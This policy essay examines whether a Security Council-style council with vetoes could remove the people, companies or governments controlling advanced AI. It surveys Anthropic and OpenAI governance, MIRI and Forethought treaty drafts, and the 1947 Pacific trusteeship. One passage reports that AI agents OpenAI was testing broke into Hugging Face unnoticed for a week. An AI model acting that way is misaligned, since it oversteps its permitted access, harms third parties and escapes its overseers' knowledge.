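# Veto-Holding Councils as Removal Bodies for the Stewards of Advanced AI

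## What would it mean for a veto-holding council to remove AI stewards?

A trustee holds power or property for the benefit of others, called the beneficiaries. AI may create a new kind of trustee. If AI systems become far more capable than people at most work, whoever controls them will have a great deal of power over everyone else, and some of the companies building such systems already say their purpose is to benefit humanity. An AI steward is a person, board, company, government or international office that controls advanced AI and has the task of using that control for others' benefit.

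Stewards may abuse their position, as trustees sometimes do. A removal body is whoever has the authority to end a steward's tenure. One candidate is a council modeled on the United Nations Security Council, where any of five great powers can veto a decision that otherwise has enough votes to pass.

### From a family trust to a trust for everyone

Suppose a grandmother in Massachusetts, the settlor in legal terms, puts a house and some savings into a trust for her two grandchildren and makes her brother the trustee. Some years later the grandchildren learn that he has been renting the house to a friend for almost nothing.

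*Section 706. Removal of trustee*, a Massachusetts statute, lets the grandmother, a grandchild or a co-trustee ask a court to remove the brother, and a judge can also act without a request. The judge can remove him for a serious breach of trust. The judge can also remove him for unfitness or a persistent failure to run the trust effectively, if removal best serves the beneficiaries. If all the beneficiaries ask for removal, the judge need not find any wrongdoing, but must find that removal serves them all, that it is consistent with the trust's purpose and that a suitable successor is available. While the case is pending, the court can issue orders to protect the house and the savings.

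A trustee can sometimes be removed without going to court. According to the lawyer Jim Milton in the ACTEC Foundation's *Removal of Trustees*, a talk for the public, the trust document may provide a way to do it, and some statutes let the settlor and all the beneficiaries do it by agreement. But judges are reluctant to let a trust exclude the courts. In 2026 a Singapore judge struck down a clause that let a family trust's protectors (people with powers to oversee the trust) settle all conflicts over it at their sole discretion. *Protectors, Private Adjudication And Powers* (2026), by the law firm Duane Morris, considers her ruling broader than necessary but concedes that the facts supported it, since one protector was himself a claimant and the protectors had decided the dispute in favour of their own side. A council whose members have a stake in the steward under review would have much the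 same problem.

Very few of these mechanisms are available when the beneficiaries are all of humanity. No court has both jurisdiction over every possible AI steward and a duty to hear complaints from anyone on Earth. There is no worldwide electorate to vote a steward out, and eight billion people can't sign an agreement the way two grandchildren can.

National courts have jurisdiction over companies, but they mostly exercise it at the request of stockholders. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, points out in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that only a corporation's stockholders have the right to elect, remove and sue its directors. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit, but it acknowledges that this status does not make them directly accountable to the public.

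Even stockholders have trouble challenging how the directors of such a company strike the balance. On July 29, 2026, the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed a stockholder complaint of this kind over a financing deal at a student lender. A summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Fiduciary Duties of PBC Directors* (2026), describes a statutory safe harbor that protects directors whose balancing decisions are informed and disinterested and meet a minimal standard of sound judgment.

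### Three kinds of steward

**A company board or trust.** This is the kind that exists today. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, benefits all of humanity. Its business is a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation appoints all the corporation's directors and can replace them at any time. Delaware News (2025), the state's news service, reported that Delaware's attorney general made that control a condition of not objecting to the company's restructuring in October 2025.

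OpenAI has a removal body, but most of its members are the people they would be removing. The advocacy group Not For Private Gain (2026) complained in September 2026 that all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the corporation's board. OpenAI had agreed to name a second Foundation-only director within a year of the restructuring, but had not done so after ten months.

At Anthropic, the removal body is separate from the company's management. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats, and its trustees have no financial interest in the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust generally elects and removes the directors who make up a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Anthropic's shares were trading by November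 20, 2026, as Zinner (2026) reported in *Anthropic After the IPO*, so members of the public can now buy shares with votes, but they can't vote on the directors whom the trust elects.

The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) listed four of them in October: a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Stubbs. The fifth seat was vacant. The trustees may well be good choices, but the beneficiaries did not choose them and cannot remove them. Stockholders can override the trustees, because a large enough supermajority can change the trust without the trustees' consent.

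A government becomes an AI steward when it takes control of the AI systems in its territory, either by owning them or by directing the companies that do. A council that removed a government as steward would end its authority over the AI, but the government would continue to run the country.

Citizens of a democracy can vote their government out, but most of the people AI stewards are meant to serve live in other countries. About twenty-four of every twenty-five people, for example, are not American and have no say in who runs the United States. There is also little sign that the strongest states would accept outside supervision. When the Security Council debated AI in September 2025, the United States rejected centralized control of AI by international bodies, and Russia argued that work in the Council would duplicate efforts elsewhere, according to the Stimson Center, a Washington research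 institute.

Several governments might pool their money, computing power and researchers to build advanced AI together, and appoint a **director of the joint project**. No such project is building the most capable systems today, so this steward is hypothetical. On paper, the director would be the easiest of the three to dismiss, because the office would exist only by agreement among the member governments, which could include a dismissal procedure in its terms. But the computers would have to be in some country, and that country might support the director.

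### How the Security Council votes

The Security Council has fifteen members, each with one vote. Five are permanent: China, France, Russia (until 1991 the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom and the United States. The other ten are elected for two-year terms. The voting rules are in Article 27 of the UN Charter, reproduced in the United Nations' *Voting System*.

The council would first have to settle whether removing a steward is a procedural matter. Procedural decisions need nine votes in favour and permanent members cannot veto them, as Security Council Report explains in *UN Security Council Working Methods*. Members disagreed in the UN's early years about which matters were procedural. Removing a steward would be hard to present as procedural.

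All other decisions need nine votes in favour and no vote against from a permanent member. Any seven members can therefore defeat a motion by not supporting it, since that leaves at most eight votes, and a single permanent member can defeat it by voting no. A motion can pass with six elected members voting against it but fail if only France does.

An abstention by a permanent member of the UN Security Council does not count as a veto. The Charter requires nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members", and some early commentators took this to mean that all five had to vote in favour. The Council departed from that reading almost at once. *Voting on resolution 2504 (2020), on Syrian humanitarian access* (Sievers and Daws, 2020) traces the practice to April 1946, when the Soviet Union abstained on a resolution about Spain and the Council treated the resolution as adopted.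 The International Court of Justice endorsed the practice in 1971. In December 1973 the Council adopted a resolution on a Middle East peace conference with ten votes, none of them from a permanent member. Four permanent members abstained and China did not take part.

A great power that has supported a steward but now finds the steward an embarrassment can abstain and let the removal pass without voting for it.

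Article 27(3) also contains an exception for conflicts of interest. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on peaceful settlement under Chapter VI of the Charter or on settlement through regional bodies under Article 52(3). Sievers and Daws note that members accepted from the outset that such an obligatory abstention would not defeat a resolution. The exception could be a starting point for reform, but it does not extend to Chapter VII, under which the Council can impose sanctions or authorize force. A permanent member that was itself the steward could therefore still veto the measures most likely to influence it.

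### What a removal needs

The judge's ruling in the Massachusetts case is only one of four things that have to be in place. The other three are easy to overlook because a working legal system supplies them.

Whoever decides to remove a steward has to know what the steward did, which could be difficult with AI. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI took a week to realize that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had made the attack public. The group also found no public evidence that the OpenAI Foundation has any staff dedicated to overseeing the corporation. This is a critic's account, and the Foundation may have help that outsiders can't see, but a council of diplomats would know less at the start than either the Foundation or the corporation.

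A removed steward needs a replacement, because an empty seat can shift power in ways that nobody voted for. In early October 2026, before the share sale, the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, counted seven seats on Anthropic's board, four of which the trust could fill. One of the four was vacant, which left three directors from the trust and three others, with the chief executive deciding ties. For a council, choosing a successor would be a second decision that could also be vetoed, so its members could all agree to remove a steward and still be unable to agree on a replacement.

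The three kinds of steward differ most in enforcement. If the grandmother's brother ignores the court, the bank will still obey it, and a sheriff can recover the keys to the house. Controlling an AI system means having access to its data centres, passwords and trained model files, which can be copied. If a company board refused to leave, the police where it operates could make it comply, provided the government there wanted them to. The host state of a joint project could do the same to its director if it wanted to. If the steward is a government, it controls the police, so the only remaining means of enforcement is pressure from other states.

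Last, a removal procedure needs a **default rule** for what happens to the steward if the council decides nothing. Either the steward stays until the council votes for removal, or the steward's mandate lapses on a fixed date unless the council votes to renew it. The family trust follows the first rule, since the brother remains trustee until a judge removes him. So did the American trusteeship of the Pacific Islands after the Second World War, which could not end without American consent. The United Nations' *Article 83* records that in 1947 the Security Council rejected one member's amendment to let the Council end the trusteeship by its own decision. Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms, which is closer to the second rule.

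Whether a veto protects or removes an AI steward depends on what happens when a motion fails. In a council with the Security Council's voting rules, one permanent member can block a motion about the director of a joint AI project even if the other fourteen members vote for it. If the director stays by default, the motion is to remove her, and the veto keeps her in her job. If her mandate lapses by default, the motion is to renew it, and the veto forces her out.

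The central worry is that a veto-holding state on the council may well gain from the conduct of a steward of advanced AI, or be the steward itself. If stewards stay in place until the council votes to remove them, that one state could block any removal. If the most powerful stewards are also the most likely to have a patron with a veto, the council could remove only those who could do the least harm.

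## Who has proposed such a council for advanced AI, and who could be removed by it?

Of the published designs for governing advanced AI, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) comes closest to a veto-holding council that can remove people. MIRI is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, whose researchers think superintelligent AI (AI that far exceeds people at every mental task) could well wipe out humanity if anyone builds it soon. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that a coalition of states led by the United States and China halt development until it is safe to continue. The council heading the coalition could dismiss only the chief of the treaty's technical body, not the board of an AI company or the government of a member state.

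### A council of two

The treaty would ban any training run that takes more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), or arithmetic steps. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above that limit. Runs above 10²² FLOP would need approval, and anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to keep it in a declared and monitored facility.

A Coalition Technical Body, headed by a Director-General, would track the chips, monitor the permitted training runs and propose changes to the limits. The Director-General would have a large say in which AI systems the rest of the world could train, but would not control a superintelligence, since the treaty forbids building one.

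An Executive Council sits above the Technical Body. Its first members are the United States and China, and it can expand. Under Article III, all "proactive" Council decisions need consensus, and a proposal without it fails. Each Council member can also veto any decision of the Technical Body. The Council appoints the Director-General for a four-year term, renewable once, and can recall her. The recall clause has no voting rule of its own.

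If a Director-General ignored evidence of a hidden data centre in China and the United States wanted to recall her, China could block the recall, because changing who holds the office looks like a proactive decision. American lawyers might reply that the draft does not define "proactive" and that a recall merely reacts to misconduct. Even if they won that argument, a majority of a two-member council is both members, so either member could keep a failing Director-General in office unless the treaty let the other act alone.

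China could protect her only until her four-year term ended. A second term requires a new appointment, which the United States could veto. Article III does not provide for a caretaker, so if the two governments could not agree on a successor, either the office would stand empty or she would stay on until they did. If she stayed on, China could keep her there by rejecting every other candidate.

It would matter less if the Director-General stayed on if the United States could stop everything she did wrong. Scher and colleagues want the Technical Body to decide quickly and any Council member to be able to veto its decisions, which is a strong safeguard against harmful ones. If the Director-General exempted a Chinese company from the training limit, the United States could cancel the exemption. Inspectors from both countries would also have to approve every run above 10²² FLOP, in writing and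 on site.

The weak point is the Director-General's emergency power. If waiting would create a security risk, she can change the limits immediately, and the change stands for thirty days before it needs the Council's approval. These limits include the 10²² FLOP threshold, below which training doesn't need the inspectors' approval. A corrupt Director-General could raise both this threshold and the treaty's upper limit, giving a patron a month of unsupervised training. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100 chips would reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days. At that rate, a data centre with 100,000 of them would reach about 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in thirty days, more than 250 times the treaty's current upper limit.

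She would have to pass off a higher limit as an urgent security measure, which would be hard. The United States would also claim that its ordinary veto applied from the first day, and the draft does not settle whether that is correct.

A veto cannot force an official to act. The Technical Body can order a pause when a training run shows worrying capabilities. If the Director-General never gives the order, the United States has no decision to veto, and any order from the Council itself would need China's agreement.

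The United States would have other ways to constrain a Director-General. The Technical Body must pass everything it learns to both governments, and each runs its own verification effort, so she would find it hard to hide information from either. Either government could also refuse to adopt a budget, though that would cripple the chip tracking too.

The treaty's other parties would have almost none of these powers. They would have no vote on a recall and no veto over the Technical Body, and they would attend Council debates only when invited. They could complain about another state's conduct, but the Council would decide how to respond. The veto over the Director-General's decisions would therefore make up for most of what the United States and China lose because neither can dismiss her alone, but it would do little for other states unless their interests matched those of one of these two.

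### Taking AI away from a state

The draft also has a rough equivalent of removal for governments. Under Article XI, the Council can find a state in breach and require it to give up AI hardware, which would end its control over whatever ran on that hardware. The Council could do this to Brazil but not to the United States or China, which have seats on the Council and could block the finding. Article III has no counterpart to the UN Charter's rule that a party to a dispute must abstain.

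The same problem arises earlier, when the Council investigates what happened. Article X provides for challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites. Each one requires consensus, so either power could refuse an inspection of its own data centres.

The other parties can act against a Council member only on their own. Under Article XII, any party with credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence may sabotage or destroy the hardware, as a last resort and without a prior vote. The Council reviews the action afterwards, but if the state that acted has a seat, it could presumably block an adverse finding. The draft's check on the strongest stewards is therefore the threat of an attack on a nuclear-armed state.

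Scher and colleagues have a good reason for wanting consensus: it protects the ban from short-term pressure, since a failed proposal leaves the limits as they are. But the same rule also governs decisions about people and states. A deadlock over a training limit keeps the cautious option in place, while a deadlock over an official or a government's hardware leaves control with whoever already has it. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in May, kept the unanimity rule.

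### A council of fifteen without a veto

An earlier draft, from September 2025, accompanied *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The draft describes a council composed like the Security Council but without its veto. Under Article III, the permanent members of the Security Council hold five of the fifteen seats, and elected members with two-year terms hold the other ten. The council appoints the Director-General. If its members cannot reach consensus within 24 hours, a simple majority decides. Under Article IV, exempting a project from the training limits takes a two-thirds majority, or ten votes.

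Under those rules, eight elected members could appoint a Director-General whom all five permanent members opposed. If the same majority could dismiss her, a state protecting her would need seven other members to refuse as well. This would prevent any one state from keeping an official in office, provided the great powers signed the agreement. In their commentary on the November draft, Scher and colleagues expect the permanent members of the Security Council to join only if the agreement serves their security and economic interests. They leave the council's membership to negotiation.

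### Votes in proportion to investment

William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought use a different model. Their *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) examines the organization that built the first global communications satellite system. The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat in 1964, with votes weighted by expected use of the system.

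The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and the founding agreements guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5%, so nothing could pass without it. Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed another 12.5% of the votes from other members, which in practice meant some European support. For budgets, contracts and launches, that requirement fell to 8.5% after sixty days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan could supply that much together, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not stop it, though most decisions were unanimous.

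Intelsat's manager was COMSAT, a private company that the American government had set up. American votes could have blocked any motion to dismiss COMSAT, but it still lost the job. The 1964 agreements were interim and obliged the United States to convene talks on permanent terms, and these opened in 1969. The definitive agreements took effect in 1973, capped the American share of votes at 40%, and transferred management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself, with a transition until 1979.

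This is a mild precedent. The United States had expected to lose its dominant position, because reaching a quick agreement in 1964 had required a promise to renegotiate. The handover still took ten years after talks opened. A manager of artificial general intelligence (AGI) might also be able to use it to resist being replaced, which COMSAT could not do with telephone satellites.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) contains a draft treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI". MacAskill offers it as unfinished work and expects to have many specifics wrong. The nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, the other eight founders would share 15%, all countries that follow the rules would share 10%, and later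 investors could buy the remaining 23%. Companies could invest but would have no vote.

The project would hire one or more AI companies to build the system, and the hired company is the steward that members would most need to be able to remove. Choosing the company is a major decision, which requires two-thirds of the votes, but the draft has no clause on ending the contract. If ending it were an ordinary decision, a simple majority would be enough, and the United States could fire the company alone. If it were a major decision, the United States would need about 15 more percentage points of the vote, roughly what the other founders hold together. Under either rule, the other members could not fire the company without the United States.

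Even the limits on American power are uncertain. In MacAskill's outline of the plan, a major decision also needs the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. The draft treaty omits this condition. If companies bought the whole 23% and nonvoting shares were not counted, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 voting shares, slightly more than two-thirds, and could make major decisions by itself. This is probably an oversight.

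MacAskill prefers this plan to a project led by the UN partly because it is less exposed to stalemate in the Security Council. For removal, the plan would reduce the number of states with a veto from five to one. As a last resort outside the voting rules, the leaders of all the founding states would also have access to kill switches in the data centres.

The treaty is interim, like Intelsat's first agreements. Members would have to make definitive arrangements within five years of the arrival of AGI or by 2045, whichever came sooner. The draft has no rule for what happens if they miss the deadline, and by then half of the project's computing power would be on American soil.

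### Proposals that leave removal for later

Rufo Guerreschi, who leads the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, objects to the veto. In his 2024 essay *As States Charge Towards Superintelligence*, he attributes the failure of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, to the need to satisfy all five veto-holders on the Security Council. He would instead start with an open intergovernmental constituent assembly, a conference of states that would write the charter of a new organization.

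This would remove the veto from the founding. The assembly's charter would determine whether anyone could remove the new organization's officials. The coalition's strategy has since moved towards the great powers. Guerreschi now describes a campaign to win over about a dozen people who could persuade President Trump to lead a global AI treaty with China. A treaty that began that way might well give each of the two countries a veto, as MIRI's would.

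Some earlier work focused on what international institutions should do and left who would run them for later. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four models. A Commission on Frontier AI would build scientific consensus, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards and possibly monitor compliance, with the International Atomic Energy Agency as one precedent. A Frontier AI Collaborative would spread access to advanced systems and perhaps develop them. An AI Safety Project would bring researchers together, as CERN does in physics.

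The power to remove a leader matters much more at some of these institutions than at others. A bad chair of the Commission could mislead governments but would control no AI, while the head of a Collaborative that built its own systems would be an AI steward in the full sense. Ho and colleagues define the models by their functions and leave open whether the institutions should be new or grow out of existing ones.

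*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a ban on AI systems above a set amount of computation, the same basic idea as MIRI's proposal. States would commit to negotiating the creation of an agency to enforce the ban. Until they agreed on one, there would be no official to appoint or remove.

In the designs that do have an official or a contractor, the rules compare as follows.

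| Design | Who might be removed | Who appoints them | Who could block removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, November 2025 | Director-General | United States and China, by consensus | Either of them, until the four-year term ends |
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, September 2025 | Director-General | Council of fifteen, by majority if consensus fails | No single state, if the same majority rule applies |
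| Forethought on the original Intelsat | COMSAT, as manager | The interim agreements of 1964 | United States, until the agreements of 1973 |
| Forethought, plan of January 2026 | The AI company under contract | Members, by two-thirds of votes | United States, with 52% of votes |

None of the four gives a role to the UN's own Trusteeship Council, which has had no territories to supervise since 1994.

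### The international bodies of late 2026

The Security Council has debated AI several times but has not acquired any power over the people who build it. It first met on the risks of AI in 2023, and the American secretary of state chaired another meeting in 2024, according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*, a Reuters report. South Korea's president chaired the debate of September 2025, according to *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*, by the civil-society project CADE. The Stimson Center found it somewhat ironic that a body whose permanent membership dates from 1945 was debating a technology that changes faster than diplomats can agree.

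Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, briefed the Council on September 23, 2026. Both are people a removal body would have to supervise. Altman told members that no person, company or country should be able to use the most powerful models to impose a worldview on everyone else, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. Amodei said the risks were bigger than any one company.

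dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) lists three suggestions from Amodei. He proposed narrow agreements that every member state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He also asked for evaluation systems that keep pace with AI development, and for common global standards for testing models. None of these would let the Council replace anyone, and requiring agreements that every state can support gives each state something close to a veto.

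Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, asked at the same meeting for stronger standards for monitoring and disclosing incidents. OpenAI's agents had attacked his company in July, and better disclosure would help any future removal body learn of such incidents.

The day before the briefing, President Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI. A government with that policy would probably use a veto to protect an American steward.

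The UN also has two newer AI bodies, which only advise or discuss. One is an independent scientific panel of forty members, whose role is to give independent insights, according to Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. The other is the Global Dialogue, a series of meetings in 2026 and 2027. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a co-chair of the panel, also spoke at the September briefing. He told governments not to accept the companies' claim that they are trapped in a race, because the race comes from the companies' own choices.

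Before Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, in late September, the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, also discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. After the meeting, the American side announced a channel for such incidents and a regular dialogue on AI, Axios reported. Through such a channel, one government could learn that a steward in the other country had lost control of something, but the channel would not let it do anything about the steward.

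On September 29, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Altman's and Amodei's, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so it gives no one the power to dismiss a signatory.

None of these international bodies can remove a person, company or government from control of an AI system. The Security Council could in principle order sanctions against a company or its chief executive, but the leading developers are in the United States and China, which can each veto such sanctions.

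National governments have more direct means. An essay in the magazine Persuasion (2026), which calls for a global moratorium on superintelligence, recounts how the Trump administration turned to export controls after Anthropic released its Fable 5 model. Washington could do that because Anthropic is an American company, and it needed no other country's vote.

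## How was the United States protected from removal as trustee of the Pacific Islands?

The UN Security Council once supervised a great power acting as a trustee. In 1947 it made the United States the administering authority, or governing state, of the Caroline, Marshall and Mariana islands in the western Pacific, except Guam, which was already American. The territory had more than 2,000 islands, fewer than 100 of them inhabited, spread over an area of ocean larger than the mainland United States.

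The United States had a veto in the body that supervised it. It also had two protections that did not depend on the veto. Its forces already held the islands, and nobody could change the terms of the trust without its consent.

### Annexation or trusteeship

Japan had governed the islands since the First World War under a mandate from the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor. A mandate, an earlier form of trusteeship, let a state administer territory it did not own. Japan broke the mandate's terms by fortifying the islands, and American forces suffered severe losses capturing them. *Micronesia and the Postwar Remaking of the Asia Pacific* (Hara, 2007) describes how the US government was then divided over what to do with them.

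The armed forces wanted the United States to own the islands. The Joint Chiefs of Staff doubted that a new international organization would last, and they wanted bases that would still be American if it collapsed. Before the Yalta conference of February 1945, Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, argued that the islands must belong to the United States "with absolute power to rule and fortify ...". In a Gallup poll of May 1944, 69% of respondents supported some sort of permanent American control and 17% opposed it.

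The State Department wanted a trusteeship with the United States as trustee. In a paper that winter, its officials warned that annexation would look like a breach of the Atlantic Charter, the Allies' wartime pledge not to seek territory. They added that annexation would make it harder to ask other states to accept supervision of their own dependent territories, and that those states might demand something in return for agreeing. They conceded that under a trusteeship the United States might clash with the supervising organization and might not get complete control of the bases.

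A week before the 1945 San Francisco conference, which wrote the UN Charter, the secretaries of state, war and the navy agreed on a common position on trusteeship. *Memorandum by the Secretaries of State, War, and Navy to President Truman* (Stettinius, Stimson and Forrestal, 1945) recommended that the conference discuss only the machinery of trusteeship and leave the choice of territories to later agreements, which would maintain American "military and strategic rights". Truman approved the recommendation.

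### Why strategic areas went to the Security Council

On the evening of April 26, 1945, the American delegation in San Francisco went through the draft trusteeship rules. The US State Department's *Minutes of the Nineteenth Meeting of the United States Delegation (A)* (1945) are informal notes, not a transcript, but they record the purpose of the rules' design unusually openly.

Senator Arthur Vandenberg asked about a hypothetical island, "X", that the military had decided was strategically necessary and American forces already held. He wanted to know whether the Charter would commit the United States to anything that weakened its control of the island.

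Admiral Willson, one of the military advisers, answered that it would not. The United States could still annex the island. If it chose a trusteeship, the states directly concerned would first have to agree on the terms. For the Japanese islands, the United States would be one of those states and could veto the terms. Most agreements would then go to the General Assembly, but one that designated the island a strategic area would go to the Security Council, where the United States would have a second veto. Willson told the delegation that the drafters had assigned strategic areas to the Council for this reason. He added that possession of the islands strengthened the American bargaining position.

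Willson had a reason to stress the protections, because some of his listeners still disliked the plan. One of them, Gates, said the Army and Navy would have preferred not to discuss trusteeship at all. General Embick thought the League had had a better chance of lasting than the new organization would, and he wanted an entire chain of island bases. Even so, Willson was explaining a draft to his own side in private and had little reason to invent a motive. The notes record no one disagreeing with him.

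The Army and Navy accepted the draft on condition of three changes. One was to add a sentence leaving later agreements to settle which territories would come under trusteeship and on what terms. Almost the same sentence became part of Article 77 of the Charter. Two years later Warren Austin, the American representative at the UN, recalled that the negotiators had regarded it as "a sort of joker".

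The final Charter followed the American plan. Under Article 82, a trusteeship agreement can designate all or part of a territory as a strategic area. Article 83 gives the Security Council all the UN's functions in strategic areas, including approving the agreement and any amendment. For all other trust territories, Article 85 gives these functions to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The trustee had to accept the agreement, so the choice between the two supervisors required its consent.

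### The terms of the trust

In November 1946, President Truman announced that the United States was prepared to place the islands under trusteeship, with itself as the administering authority (Truman Library, 1946). He sent the other members of the Security Council a draft of the terms, and the Council adopted most of it the following April in resolution 21 (UN Security Council, 1947).

Under Article 3 of the agreement, the United States had full powers of administration, legislation and jurisdiction over the territory. Article 5 allowed it to build naval, military and air bases there and to station troops, which the League's mandate had forbidden Japan to do. In return, the United States had to protect the islanders against the loss of their land, improve their health and education, and help them develop towards self-government or independence.

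The UN normally supervised trust territories through annual reports, petitions from inhabitants and periodic visits. Article 13 let the United States decide how far this supervision applied in any part of the Pacific islands it closed for security reasons. If American officials had mistreated people on a closed island, the United States could have kept UN visitors away from the evidence.

Britain wanted the agreement to require the United States to notify the Council whenever it closed an area. Austin refused to change the text, but he put on record that his government would give such notice, and the British accepted his assurance. The United States did notify the Council when it closed Eniwetok and Bikini, the atolls where it tested nuclear weapons, to visiting missions. According to the United Nations commentary on Article 83, the Council considered neither closure.

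Article 15 of the trusteeship agreement prohibited altering, amending or terminating it without the consent of the administering authority. Article 2 named the United States as that authority, so even transferring the islands to another trustee would have required American consent. Because the agreement had no expiry date, the United States would remain trustee if the Council did nothing.

### How Japan lost the islands

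The UN Security Council voted on the terms at its 124th meeting, on April 2, 1947. *Security Council Official Records* (1947) shows that the eleven members spent much of the afternoon discussing how the previous trustee had lost its position. Representatives of five other governments sat at the table without a vote, and nobody spoke as the islanders' own representative.

Poland's representative, Oskar Lange, wanted the preamble to declare that Japan had violated its mandate and thereby forfeited it. He hoped to set a precedent under which any state that left the UN would automatically lose its trust territories. Austin backed the wording, arguing that every legal system he knew lets one party declare an agreement forfeit when the other party breaks its essence.

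Several members thought this was legally unsound. Colonel Hodgson of Australia replied that a breach does not end a mandate until the proper authority declares it ended. Eelco van Kleffens of the Netherlands, one of the invited governments, argued that if Japan's violations had ended its rights under the mandate, they must also have ended its duties, so a trustee could gain complete freedom of action by breaking the rules. An automatic lapse for AI stewards would have the same flaw, because a company that broke its mandate might keep the AI and lose only its obligations.

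Faris El-Khouri of Syria had the opposite worry. He argued that if the Council gave a reason for ending Japan's mandate, it would always have to give one, and would lose the right to end a trust without special grounds.

Austin then proposed a neutral sentence stating only that the mandate had ended. Five members voted for it and six abstained, but it needed seven votes to pass. The Council adopted a preamble that mentions only that Japan had ceased to exercise authority in the islands as a result of the war. The Council thus set no precedent for removing a trustee for misconduct. Austin's principle might later have been useful against the United States if it had violated the essence of its own agreement, but his draft barred termination without American consent.

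### An offer the United States could withdraw

Later in the meeting, the Council considered a clause entitling citizens and companies of all UN members to equal treatment in the islands, except that the United States could favour its own citizens and companies. Britain proposed deleting the exception. Before the vote, Austin explained what his government would do.

The United States was both a party to the agreement and a member of the Council judging it, so it would be "sitting on both sides of the table". Austin did not think it ethical to use a veto in that position. He would abstain on the British amendment, though he would otherwise have voted against it. He also warned members not to rely on an American veto to protect them from the consequences of their votes, since the United States might have to withdraw its offer if an amendment was unacceptable.

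The abstention resembles the Charter's rule that a party to a dispute must not vote on its peaceful settlement, and Austin seems to have been sincere. But the United States gave up very little by abstaining, because it could still withdraw. A veto would have blocked one amendment, whereas withdrawal would have cancelled the whole trusteeship and left the islands under American military occupation with no UN supervision. Six members voted against the British amendment and three for it.

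The other members had some influence before they approved the agreement. At the Soviet Union's request, the United States gave up a phrase allowing it to govern the islands as an integral part of the United States. It also accepted independence as a possible goal, along with a reference to the freely expressed wishes of the people concerned. Washington made these concessions because it wanted international approval, but it did not concede the power to end the trust.

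### The Soviet amendment

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, proposed rewriting Article 15 so that the Council could alter, amend or end the agreement by its own decision. Everyone accepted that the Council could approve the agreement and amend the draft, so he argued that it should keep equivalent powers once the agreement was in force. He added that the Council might one day find the terms obsolete. He said he did not want to limit the rights of the United States, which the Charter defined.

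Austin replied that the trustee would not know "from one day to the next where he stood". He argued that a trusteeship agreement needed at least two parties, and that the amendment would give control to the party whose only role was to approve the agreement. Fernand van Langenhove of Belgium also argued from general law that nobody can change an agreement without the consent of those who made it.

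Hodgson called the Soviet amendment absurd for a different reason. He argued that the United States could veto any Council decision to end the trust, so American consent would be necessary with or without the amendment.

If that was right, it is unclear why the United States resisted so firmly. The meeting's president, Quo Tai-chi of China, saw that Gromyko was assuming a Council decision would include an American vote in favour, although Austin had just announced that the United States would not use its veto in this matter. Without the veto, the amendment would let the Council end the trust against the trustee's will.

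Austin did not say whether the United States would also refrain from a veto if the Council later voted on ending the trust, but he did say that he didn't want the trustee's term to depend on whether "it saw fit to exercise a veto". A veto and a consent clause can block the same decision. To use the veto, however, the American representative would have had to vote publicly to keep his own government as trustee, and do it again every time another member raised the subject. Under Article 15 he could simply withhold consent. The Soviet amendment would probably not have allowed the Council to remove the United States, but it would have made staying more embarrassing.

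Quo proposed a compromise that would let members change the agreement "in accordance with the provisions of the Charter". Gromyko accepted, provided that the wording also covered termination. Austin answered, "No; definitely not." Lange then proposed a similar text. Sir Alexander Cadogan of Britain asked what was in the Charter about ending a trust, and El-Khouri replied, "Nothing." El-Khouri later added that the Charter at least implied that a trust would end, because its goal was self-government or independence.

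The votes that day were as follows.

| Proposal | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| British: no special treatment for American citizens and companies | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Soviet: the Council can end the trust by its own decision | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Polish: changes and termination only as the Charter provides | 4 | 3 | 4 |
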